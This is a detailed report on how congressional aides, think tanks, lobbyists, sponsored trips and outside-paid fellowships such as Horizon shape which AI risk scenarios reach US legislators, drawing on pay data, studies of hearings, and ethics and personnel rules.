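# Who brings AI scenarios to US officials: congressional staff, outside-paid fellows and funded think tanks

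## Why does Congress rely on outsiders to explain AI?

Members of the United States Congress learn about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly second-hand. They rarely read technical forecasts themselves, so an aide reads one or hears it summarised at a briefing, then passes on what is relevant to a bill or hearing. Some of these aides are paid from outside Congress, and much of the material aides use comes from organisations outside government.

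Outsiders often bring Congress AI scenarios, which are descriptions of a possible future involving AI, offered as a reason to act. A typical scenario describes a person with no laboratory training using a chatbot to make a dangerous virus, and is offered as a reason for Congress to make companies test for that risk before they release a model. A broker is a person or organisation that selects, summarises and passes on such scenarios but may not have written them, such as a committee aide who condenses a stack of papers into a two-page memo for the chair. A think tank, such as the RAND Corporation, is a non-profit research organisation that produces policy analysis for officials. An outside-paid fellow works full time in a government office for a limited term while a non-government body pays the salary. For example, the fellowship programme TechCongress places technologists with members and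 committees, where they write memos, do research and staff hearings.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have mapped where members of Congress can get technical advice. Inside Congress, they can turn to their own aides, committee aides and two support agencies, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The outside sources are the executive branch, universities, think tanks, non-profits, lobbyists and the National Academies. Fellows and staff on loan from agencies fall between the two groups. The outside list is longer, partly because of how Congress staffs itself and partly because it defunded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

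### Who works for a legislator

Each member has a personal office that handles everything from constituents' problems with federal agencies to the member's votes. Its legislative assistants divide up the policy subjects, and one of them covers AI. Each committee has one staff for the majority, under the chair, and another for the minority, under the ranking member, who leads that party on the committee. Committee staff plan hearings, choose witnesses and draft bills.

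The latest pay figures come from two Congressional Research Service studies, *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) and a companion study of House committees.

| Job in the House | Median pay in 2025 (in 2026 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Staff assistant, personal office | $61,643 |
| Legislative assistant, personal office | $80,110 |
| Legislative director, personal office | $122,657 |
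| Professional staff member, committee | $129,509 |
| Staff director, committee | $228,032 |

House staff salaries have a floor of $45,000 and, for 2026, a ceiling of $228,000. The ceiling has not kept up with inflation, since the 2001 limit for personal offices would be worth about $262,000 today. The median legislative assistant earned nearly 18 per cent more in 2025 than in 2016, after inflation. But according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, companies such as Google, OpenAI and Nvidia offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match. Many of the people who understand the technology best therefore work for firms with a direct interest in how Congress regulates it.

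It is hard to establish how many congressional aides have technical training, because the public payroll records that most research on staff relies on contain nothing on education or work experience. That leaves testimony. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce, and scarcer on the right. He said aides come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Hammond's foundation trains congressional staff in AI policy, so it has some stake in that claim, but aides reported a similar lack well before the current wave of AI. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 per cent of senior staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had.

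Aides also leave, and LegiStorm (2026), a company that sells data on Congress, tracks their turnover. On its salary-weighted turnover index for 2025, the average House office scored 0.72, compared with 0.29 in the Senate. LegiStorm also counted a record 866 members and aides who left Congress for lobbying that year, while 125 lobbyists moved the other way. Moves into lobbying are usually high in the year after a presidential election, but 2025 exceeded every earlier post-election year.

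It is less clear whether aides leave sooner than they used to. A Congressional Research Service study found that median tenure in 13 House office jobs did not change between 2006 and 2016, and that it grew in three others. But House turnover in 2022 was the second highest since at least 2001, according to LegiStorm, even though the House had just raised office budgets by 21 per cent and introduced the pay floor.

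Since then budgets have stayed flat, and offices have filled the gap with temporary workers. *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, an analysis of House payrolls by Omar Awan, a former strategy director in the chamber's administrative office, puts interns and other non-permanent staff at about 19 per cent of working capacity, close to the 21 per cent for legislative staff. The number of core entry-level jobs, in which future policy aides used to learn the work, fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Only 13 per cent of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or come back to it. Awan told House appropriators in *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026) that chronic underinvestment had caused offices to lose institutional knowledge. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, said in Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* (2026) that lobbyists gain more sway over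 an office as it loses that knowledge.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

For two decades Congress employed its own technologists. It hired them in response to a complaint that was more about the executive branch than industry. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett observed that committees too often took expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces that complaint through a decade of hearings to October 1972, when Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act. The act created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give legislators early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

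To start a study, the head of a committee sent a request to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. If the board approved, OTA's staff convened a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The report set out options without recommending one. The committee received the full text, and every member could have a summary. OTA produced about 750 publications this way, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. The most thorough cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

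OTA's balanced board was not enough to make it trusted. Erica Goldman, who went through the agency's archives for the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), writes that by 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. Matters improved once the board stopped involving itself in hiring and choosing panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused.

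Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. Critics called its reports slow, expensive and sometimes biased, but their main argument was that OTA duplicated work that other bodies did or could do. Goldman's explanation is that too few members ever used it. The two accounts are compatible, because an agency that serves mainly committee leaders has few defenders when a new majority wants to cut spending. Goldman's account is the harder one for anyone who wants to revive OTA, because it implies that most members won't ask for good independent advice even when it is available.

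### What CRS and GAO do instead

Two older agencies took over parts of the job. CRS answers questions from members and committees and writes nonpartisan background reports. GAO mainly audits federal programmes, but from 2002 Congress pushed it to assess technologies too, and by 2019 it had published 16 assessments. That year it set up a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and a plan to reach 140. By mid-2026 the team had more than 100.

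Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the GAO team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. In November 2026, a group of policy experts and organisations went further in a letter to congressional leaders, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026). They argued that the culture, focus and mission of GAO and CRS will keep both from doing what OTA did. They want an office that deals directly with members, answers technical questions within weeks and anticipates problems. The letter does not document its claim about culture, and several signatories run organisations that advise Congress themselves.

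The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, found that there is no central hub to direct an office's questions to the right expert. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would give Congress a science adviser and a deputy, one drawn from CRS and the other from GAO. The adviser would hold monthly off-the-record briefings with experts from industry and academia and keep a database of available science fellows. Outsiders would still supply much of the expertise, but the adviser would organise them.

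The support agencies have also shrunk overall, although GAO's science team has grown. According to *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*, an undated R Street Institute commentary, the agencies have 39 per cent fewer staff than in 1994, and committees have 33 per cent fewer.

### Attempts to bring the office back

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so it could reopen the office with just an appropriation. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. Bills to update the office's design have also failed. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) lists 32 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans for the House version, which died in committee. Its successor had 11 Democratic sponsors and again no Republicans, according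 to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023).

Mark Takano of California introduced the newest attempt, H.R. 10946, on 29 October 2026 with three fellow Democrats, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, who had co-written a long draft law on advanced AI models earlier that year. The announcement from Beyer's office, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), quotes Takano as saying that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future".

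The bill would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and address the old complaint about its speed by requiring it to answer any question within two weeks. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, adds that the office would have to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. They would bring current knowledge but make the office somewhat less independent, since an engineer on leave from an AI company would still have a job there to return to.

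The bill doesn't specify an amount of funding, and the suggested figures vary widely. Will gives $6 million as the most recent request, the same amount the House approved in 2019. Signatories of the November letter ask for $20 million. OTA itself cost $22 million a year when it closed in 1995, or between $45 million and $48 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who heads the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that an equivalent office would now need closer to $100 million a year. He also signed the letter asking for $20 million, which would pay for premises and a first group of staff rather than an office on the old scale. Even before adjusting for inflation, $6 million is little more than a quarter of OTA's 1995 budget. Takano introduced the bill with about two months left in the session, which left little time to pass it, so the letter's signatories asked leaders to pursue the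 funding separately, possibly in the spending measure due in December.

### Why Congress has not hired the experts itself

Kosar thinks Congress depends on outsiders by choice. The Constitution lets Congress set the size and funding of its support agencies, and the whole legislative budget is a tiny fraction of federal spending. Kosar welcomes privately funded technology fellowships, particularly when they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Kosar thinks legislators need a broker who can help them see "what they're not being told". That requires more than passing scenarios along, and a company-sponsored briefing is unlikely to provide it.

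Kosar concedes that, because of pay, Congress will not get people from the cutting edge of AI. It could still hire people who know far more than the average legislator, which is enough for most of the work. The pay figures partly support this. Under the existing ceiling, an office could pay a specialist almost three times what the median legislative assistant earns, but because the office's budget is fixed, that salary would displace two or three other aides. Central agencies avoid this problem because hundreds of offices share the expert, which is the best practical argument for something like OTA.

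The remaining obstacle is political. Voters tend to believe that Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to campaign for more, even when they know what they lack. A member who fights for a new office also takes the criticism alone, although the other 534 members would share its advice. Think tank briefings are free, and a fellow paid by an outside group doesn't draw on the member's salary budget.

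## Where do staff choose which AI scenarios reach a legislator?

Outsiders offer Congress far more advice than any legislator has time for, so aides decide which AI scenarios go into a memo, a hearing, a list of questions or a bill. Aides also choose whose briefings, courses and trips to accept, which affects what they later pass on. Some of these choices leave a public record, but it rarely includes the scenarios an aide left out.

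### The briefing memo

Several days before a hearing, committee staff brief the members and send them a memo, according to a checklist from the Congressional Research Service. Staff also write the opening statements. In a member's personal office, the assistant who covers AI usually drafts the memo, and the legislative director or chief of staff turns it into a recommendation. A two-page memo has room for only a few scenarios, and staff can most easily drop those that fall outside the committee's subject or don't suggest anything the member could do.

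Some committees post their hearing memos online, but memos written for a single member normally stay private because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress. Researchers who want to know what staff read therefore have to look at what committees cite.

The largest study of this kind is *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026). It covers about 2 million documents that 231 think tanks and more than 100 federal, state and city bodies published between 1998 and September 2021. Government bodies had cited 81,163 of these documents. For the 48,944 that cited no scientific publications, government bodies relied mainly on one another. For the 32,219 that cited at least one, they turned most often to think tanks, especially in Congress.

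That comparison covers only think tanks, government bodies and intergovernmental organisations. It leaves out universities and companies, so it doesn't show that aides would consult a think tank before a professor or a lobbyist. The threshold for science is also low, at a single citation.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether committees favour think tanks on their own side, using 33,336 documents from House committees and 15,816 from Senate committees. Committees drew more on left-leaning think tanks when Democrats controlled the chamber and more on right-leaning ones when Republicans did, most clearly in the House. Think tanks also favoured their own side, with left-leaning ones citing each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. When think tanks used scientific research, both sides cited fewer allies and more institutions that the study classes as non-ideological,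 such as RAND. A scenario from RAND may therefore be usable in more offices than the same scenario from a partisan group.

These are correlations, and the data end more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence about the current debate over AI. The data also leave out private briefings and personal contacts, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

An aide who writes a memo also has to guess what voters would think, and aides often guess wrong. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, 101 of whom replied, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. The survey asked what share of constituents agreed with each of five policy statements, and the paper compared the answers with estimates from large opinion polls. Support for background checks on gun sales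 was underestimated by 91 per cent of aides, and support for limits on carbon dioxide by 78 per cent. Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups made larger errors.

The survey also included a list experiment, a method for asking about things people don't like to admit. Half the respondents see a list of statements, and the other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, so the difference between the two groups' averages shows how common the sensitive one is. By this method, about 45 per cent of senior aides had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave money to their member's campaign, though the figure is rough because the sample was so small. In a separate experiment, aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than if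 it came from ordinary constituents.

None of the five statements concerned AI, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did not measure what aides told their members. But offices hear from voters constantly about guns and the minimum wage. Aides have had much less practice judging what voters think about AI, so their guesses about AI are unlikely to be better than their guesses on those issues.

### The hearing witnesses

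Nobody has a right to testify before a House committee. Staff look for candidates, often interview them, and consider which viewpoints to include and who should speak first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The chair makes the final decision. Since the early 1970s, House rules have allowed the minority to demand a day of hearings with its own witnesses. It rarely does so, because the majority usually invites some of the minority's choices after negotiation (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In a guide to procedure, House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) write that some committees customarily let the minority choose a third of the witnesses, and others let it choose one on each panel.

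The witnesses' names and usually the transcript become public. The people whom staff considered and rejected do not appear in either.

*How Are Politicians Informed*, a 2023 study by Ban, Park and You, provides the fullest evidence on who is invited to congressional hearings. It covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. About 25 per cent of witnesses were government officials, 9 per cent came from corporations, and 8 per cent from think tanks and universities combined. Committees now hear about a fifth as many witnesses as they did in the late 1970s, so each invitation matters more.

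Ban and colleagues found that when House committees explored an issue without a specific bill, they invited larger shares of officials, researchers and corporations. Once there was a bill, they called more witnesses from a wider range of groups, with larger shares from unions, trade associations and membership organisations. The researchers think this is because committees start by learning about a problem and later need to find out who will support or oppose their solution. If that holds for AI, think tanks have their best chance of presenting a scenario while members are still deciding what the problem is.

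The mix of witnesses also varied with party control. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, officials' share was 2.6 percentage points lower. The share from think tanks and universities was about two points higher, a sizeable change given that their average share was 9.3 per cent.

Ban and colleagues studied the two House committees that had used the Office of Technology Assessment most before it closed in 1995. The Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee had requested 55 of its reports between 1990 and 1995. After the closure, their share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24 per cent compared with other committees. Staff had apparently relied on the office to help them find and judge scientists. But Congress also cut committee staff that year, so some of the drop may be because there were fewer people to arrange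 hearings.

### An invented example: four witnesses in two weeks

Suppose a House subcommittee chair wants to hold a hearing in two weeks on the future of advanced AI, with no bill attached. The aide in charge used to work on telephone regulation. She has four witness seats to fill, and under either custom the minority gets one of them.

The staffer writes the memo first, then calls people she already knows: a think tank researcher who briefed her in the spring, a trade association, and a former colleague who now works for an AI company. They suggest eleven names. Five can't come on that date, and two can't write testimony in time. Those who can do both mostly work for organisations with an office in Washington and staff to help them. After a few more calls, she gives the chair three possible lists, each with a likely choice for the minority's witness.

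| Possible list | Majority's three witnesses | Minority's witness | Futures the committee hears about | Laws these would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Biosecurity researcher, former intelligence official, head of safety at an AI company | Computer scientist | A novice makes a virus with a chatbot's help; people can no longer correct or stop an AI system | Tests before release, or licensing, under which a company needs government permission to develop or release advanced AI |
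| Competition | China analyst, chip executive, start-up founder | Union economist | China overtakes the United States; office workers lose their jobs | Export controls, quicker permits for data centres, help for displaced workers |
| Everyday harm | Fraud investigator, civil rights lawyer, hospital manager | Trade association lawyer | Cloned voices trick pensioners; software wrongly refuses treatment; strict rules delay useful products | Audits, a right to appeal, limits on liability |

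All twelve witnesses might be honest and well qualified. But if the chair picks the first list, the committee will probably hear nothing about cloned voices. The next aide who searches the transcript for reasons to legislate will find testimony about viruses instead. The minority can add one scenario but can't remove the other three. The transcript won't mention the phone calls, the eleven names or the two lists the chair turned down.

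### The questions

House rules give each member five minutes to question each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. That allows a few exchanges about testimony that may run to many pages, and members often work from questions their staff have written. In the invented hearing, an aide could have the member ask the AI company's witness how soon a chatbot might help a novice make a virus, or what safety testing would cost a small competitor. Both questions are reasonable, but the first draws attention to the danger and the second to the burden of regulation.

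After a hearing, committee staff may send witnesses further questions and write a summary of their testimony. Members who missed the hearing may see only the summary. The transcript normally includes the spoken questions under the name of the member who asked them, but it won't show whether a think tank or company suggested the wording.

### Findings and definitions in a bill

Many bills open with findings, which are statements of why Congress should act. Findings rarely require anyone to do anything, but they put a scenario into the text, where later bills can copy it. Definitions matter more because they determine who has to comply. Aides usually settle both with help from the chamber's lawyers, and the sponsoring member approves them.

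New York's RAISE Act shows how a definition can favour one scenario. The act was written to apply to large companies that spend over $100 million on AI models, according to Moore (2026), in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*. That threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from the most powerful systems, but it excludes a small firm whose cheap software unfairly rejects job applicants. A definition based on how people use a system would cover that firm, though it might miss a dangerous model before its release.

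Congress publishes each version of a bill after its introduction, so anyone can see when a threshold changes, but usually not who asked for the change or which definitions aides rejected before the first public draft.

### Private briefings and lobbying

An aide can accept a private briefing with a single email. The host picks the speaker and subject, and decides what to leave out. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings supply technical knowledge that offices lack, with messages that match the companies' interests. Think tanks also choose which scenarios to present, even when they have nothing to sell.

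There is almost no public record of briefings. A registered lobbyist's employer files a quarterly report listing its total lobbying spending, the issues it lobbied on and the chambers it contacted. The report doesn't include the aide's name or what anyone said. If a think tank's briefing doesn't count as lobbying, the think tank files no report for it.

The totals do show how much effort companies are making. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

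Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Transformer puts Meta's 2025 spending at $26 million and Google's at $16.5 million, compared with $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Meta and Google also lobby on many other subjects, so these figures overstate their spending on AI lobbying.

POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so the totals combine lobbying for stricter rules with lobbying against them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

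Studies of lobbying have repeatedly found that groups concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation. Legislators care about several issues but have too little time and staff to work on them all. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and labour reduces the work needed to pursue one of those issues. This help expands the legislator's budget of time and staff without changing the legislator's preferences.

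Suppose an office has 40 hours a month for technology policy, and an AI bill and a rural broadband bill would each take 40 hours. If a think tank does half the work on the AI bill, the office can finish it and still get halfway through the broadband bill. A member who doesn't care about AI gains nothing from this help. Hall and Deardorff compare this kind of help to a matching grant, because it is useful only if the office also works on the bill.

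Hall and Deardorff's theory also explains why offices seek out think tanks with no campaign money to give. Their paper mentions the Cato Institute and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities among the groups that educate legislators, and notes that few such groups have a political action committee. These groups would have little to offer if lobbying were mainly a trade of donations for votes.

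If the theory holds for AI, safety groups will mostly help members who already worry about catastrophe, and chip companies will mostly help those who already worry about China. Congress could then produce many more bills and hearings about both scenarios without any member changing their mind.

But the theory works best when legislators already know what they want. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, though they think the conditions for it are fairly uncommon. AI may be an exception, since some members tell their aides to do something about it without saying what. In those offices, the first persuasive briefing could shape the member's view as well as save the aide some work.

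### Courses for serving aides

A course can influence which scenarios an aide takes seriously before there is any bill to work on. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which, despite its name, is a training programme for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. It also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network for more senior policymakers. According to Transformer, the network offers dinners, sessions with experts, and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The organisers choose the speakers. Dinners in Washington don't produce the travel disclosures that trips do.

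Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff, and the boot camp's programme is public because the university pays for their travel. The Clerk of the House's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) lists eight House participants for the session held on 11–13 August. The university selected the invitees because their work involved AI. It estimated the cost at about $2,100 per person, but the flights were cheaper than expected.

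Most of the teachers were Stanford academics. They covered chips, data, health care, education, robotics, energy, national security and faked media. Speakers from Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz joined a panel on the role of business, and OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke at a dinner about competition and open innovation. A session on risk covered safety-critical systems such as driverless cars and autonomous aircraft. Another covered AI agents and worries about handing control to them.

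None of the 17 numbered sessions was mainly about AI-assisted biological attacks or human extinction. An aide whose only training was this boot camp would know far more about AI in hospitals than about the catastrophe scenarios that safety groups present. The course description also lists a three-hour simulation of a National Security Council crisis, but the final timetable does not include it.

### Sponsored trips

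Congress tightened its travel rules in 2007 after lobbyists used trips to entertain members and staff (The Washington Times, 2026). A House aide now needs advance approval from both the employing member and the Ethics Committee, and must file a report afterwards. Under the rules on the Stanford form, a sponsor that employs registered lobbyists can pay only for attendance at a one-day event. Universities and sponsors without lobbyists can pay for longer trips. The restriction applies only to the sponsor's own lobbyists, so a non-profit can take aides to visit companies that lobby heavily.

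The ITI Institute is a non-profit whose parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, represents technology companies. In May 2026 it took House aides to Austin, Texas, for three days. According to the Clerk of the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026), it invited 77 aides because of their work on technology policy. Those who went visited Google, Dell, Amazon, Cisco, AMD, Samsung and Applied Materials, and heard from Nvidia at dinner. They toured the University of Texas's supercomputing centre and a robotics laboratory, and saw AI systems at a baseball ground.

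The programme focused mainly on how technology supports American competitiveness. No speaker came from a union, a consumer group or an AI safety organisation. Seeing a chip factory is useful for someone who writes rules about chips, but nobody on the agenda was there to explain what the companies might prefer to leave out.

In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reported that a dozen aides returned from a trip to Austin four days before Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Shaw linked the trip to the bill, a 269-page draft that would require audits of large AI developers and stop states from passing new AI rules for three years. The institute's parent praised the draft.

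The disclosure form supports a weaker version of that story. Twelve aides had accepted, but two did not attend, including the aide to Valerie Foushee whom Shaw counts among the travellers. A draft of that length was probably close to finished when the trip ended on 28 May, a week before the release. The institute had invited two of Obernolte's aides and nobody from Trahan's office, and none of the ten who went worked for either sponsor. Three of the ten worked for the Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees AI, and may have helped with the draft. A filing with the Clerk of the House (2026) shows that Brett Guthrie, the committee's chair, authorised the trip for one of them. The form shows whom the companies met, but not whether the meetings changed the bill.

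Another non-profit, the Innovative Future Collective, has taken House and Senate aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. The aides visited Meta, Amazon and the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril. A fundraising firm that works for Senate Democrats set up the collective in December 2024. Moore found that 12 of the 15 people on its advisory committee were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies. The collective says the trips show lawmakers what AI can do, but it publishes little about the policies discussed during them.

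These trips continued an existing practice. In August 2025, sponsors paid for congressional aides to travel to hear from Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) noted that watchdog groups are typically missing from the agendas of such trips.

Privately funded congressional travel costs little compared with lobbying. JNS's *Israel tops list of privately funded congressional travel destinations in 2026* (2026) reports that private sponsors spent about $1.62 million on all congressional travel in the first four months of 2026, more than a quarter of it on trips to Israel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent more than four times that total on lobbying in a single quarter. The public can look up an hour-by-hour timetable of the Austin trip, but a lobbyist's meeting with the same aides in Washington would leave no comparable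 record.

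## How do outside-paid fellows get into congressional offices, and what may they do there?

Some of the aides who write memos and draft bills are fellows whose salaries come from outside Congress. The most disputed source of AI fellows is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that grew out of a 2022 programme at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of that movement prioritises catastrophic risks from AI, meaning possible harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Critics fear that Horizon's fellows bring this priority into the offices where they work. Horizon says the offices decide what fellows do.

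### From application to the next job

Horizon recruits about a year ahead. For its 2027 cohort, it asked for written applications by 30 August 2026. It planned to follow these with interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants should know a technology such as AI or biotechnology well, but self-study counts and they need no policy experience. These details come from Horizon's notice, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which also describes three levels of fellow.

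| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term | Possible host offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of work, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 or more years of work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years of work, with leadership experience | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks |

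Every fellow also receives $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. A mid-level fellow in a House member's office would therefore earn about 60 per cent more than the median legislative assistant did in 2025, and about as much as the median professional on a House committee's staff.

Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the fellowship should not pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. At the fellowship's new rates, a fellow who wants to stay on as a legislative assistant would usually have to take a large pay cut, though a committee job might pay as much as the fellowship.

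From January to March, the new fellows train part-time online while keeping their existing jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of technology policy experts.

Fellows start looking for a host office in April. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Each office then decides whom to take. Horizon says that nearly all fellows find a host and that most receive several offers. Its introductions probably have a large influence on which offices an engineer who has never worked in Washington approaches.

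Full-time work usually begins in the summer, when Horizon starts paying the salary. A fellow may get a second term, and Zwetsloot said in 2023 that someone could spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress, or the reverse. For example, a fellow could write papers at RAND for a year and then help a senator assess research for a year.

The latest notice doesn't give a cohort size. A job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, says more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements between 2022 and early 2026. The previous year's fellowship notice, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, mentioned a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni, and the latest one says more than 100. The increase suggests an intake of about 15 people a year.

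Most of the fellows seem to go to agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. An earlier evaluation for donors, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reported that 100 per cent had stayed in policy and public service, although Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. Neither figure shows how many alumni work in Congress. But with rates this high, a one-year fellowship can influence who advises officials long after it ends.

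### TechCongress and the AAAS group

TechCongress, which places technologists only in Congress, brought 16 fellows to Washington in January 2026 for three weeks of orientation. Its placement list, *Where They're Serving*, includes 15 of them. Ten went to personal offices, six of them Democratic and four Republican, and five went to House committees.

Nine of the 15 fellows have AI among their listed subjects, often alongside data privacy, energy or the future of work. Two work on semiconductor policy, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one for the House select committee on China. None of the descriptions mentions catastrophic risk or biological weapons, but each is only a line or two long, so a fellow could be working on either under a label such as "AI governance".

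TechCongress has placed 123 fellows since it began, and about a quarter of them (30) became full-time congressional staff, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. Horizon's 90 per cent includes jobs throughout policy and government, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) assembled a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows for the Senate in 2023. The fellows had worked in universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to the law firm Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). They spent a year with the Senate Banking Committee or in the offices of Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds. Horizon now has an unrelated AI Rapid Response Fellowship for the executive branch.

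Five AI companies supplied about 35 per cent of the money for the AAAS group. They were helping to pay for the advice the Senate received on AI while it was considering how to regulate them. They had a more direct financial interest than Open Philanthropy, whose stated aim was to reduce risk.

### Which law allows this?

In its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government, and the Washington Examiner later repeated the claim. The Act supports the claim for federal agencies, but not for the offices of members and committees of Congress.

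The act lets the head of a "Federal agency" borrow an employee from certain outside organisations for up to two years, and extend the loan for up to two more. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code defines the term to cover executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition doesn't mention the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" from the legislative branch, but a senator's staff is hard to describe as an agency. The definition still includes the Office of Technology Assessment, so Congress could use the act to borrow experts if it reopened that office.

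Fellowships in Congress depend instead on each chamber's rules. In 1977 the House banned private funding of its official work, and its ethics committee interpreted the ban to include donated labour. The committee made an exception for fellowships and internships that mainly educate the participant and do not give special interests an undue advantage. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) adds that someone independent of the host office should run the programme, and that members and their aides may not raise money for it if it places people in their own office. Members may choose which participants they accept.

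Under the manual, a fellow also should not receive duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, or anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, except by adding to the fellow's own knowledge. In the manual's example, a scientist spends a year with the Science Committee while her pharmaceutical company keeps paying her. The committee may accept her help as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

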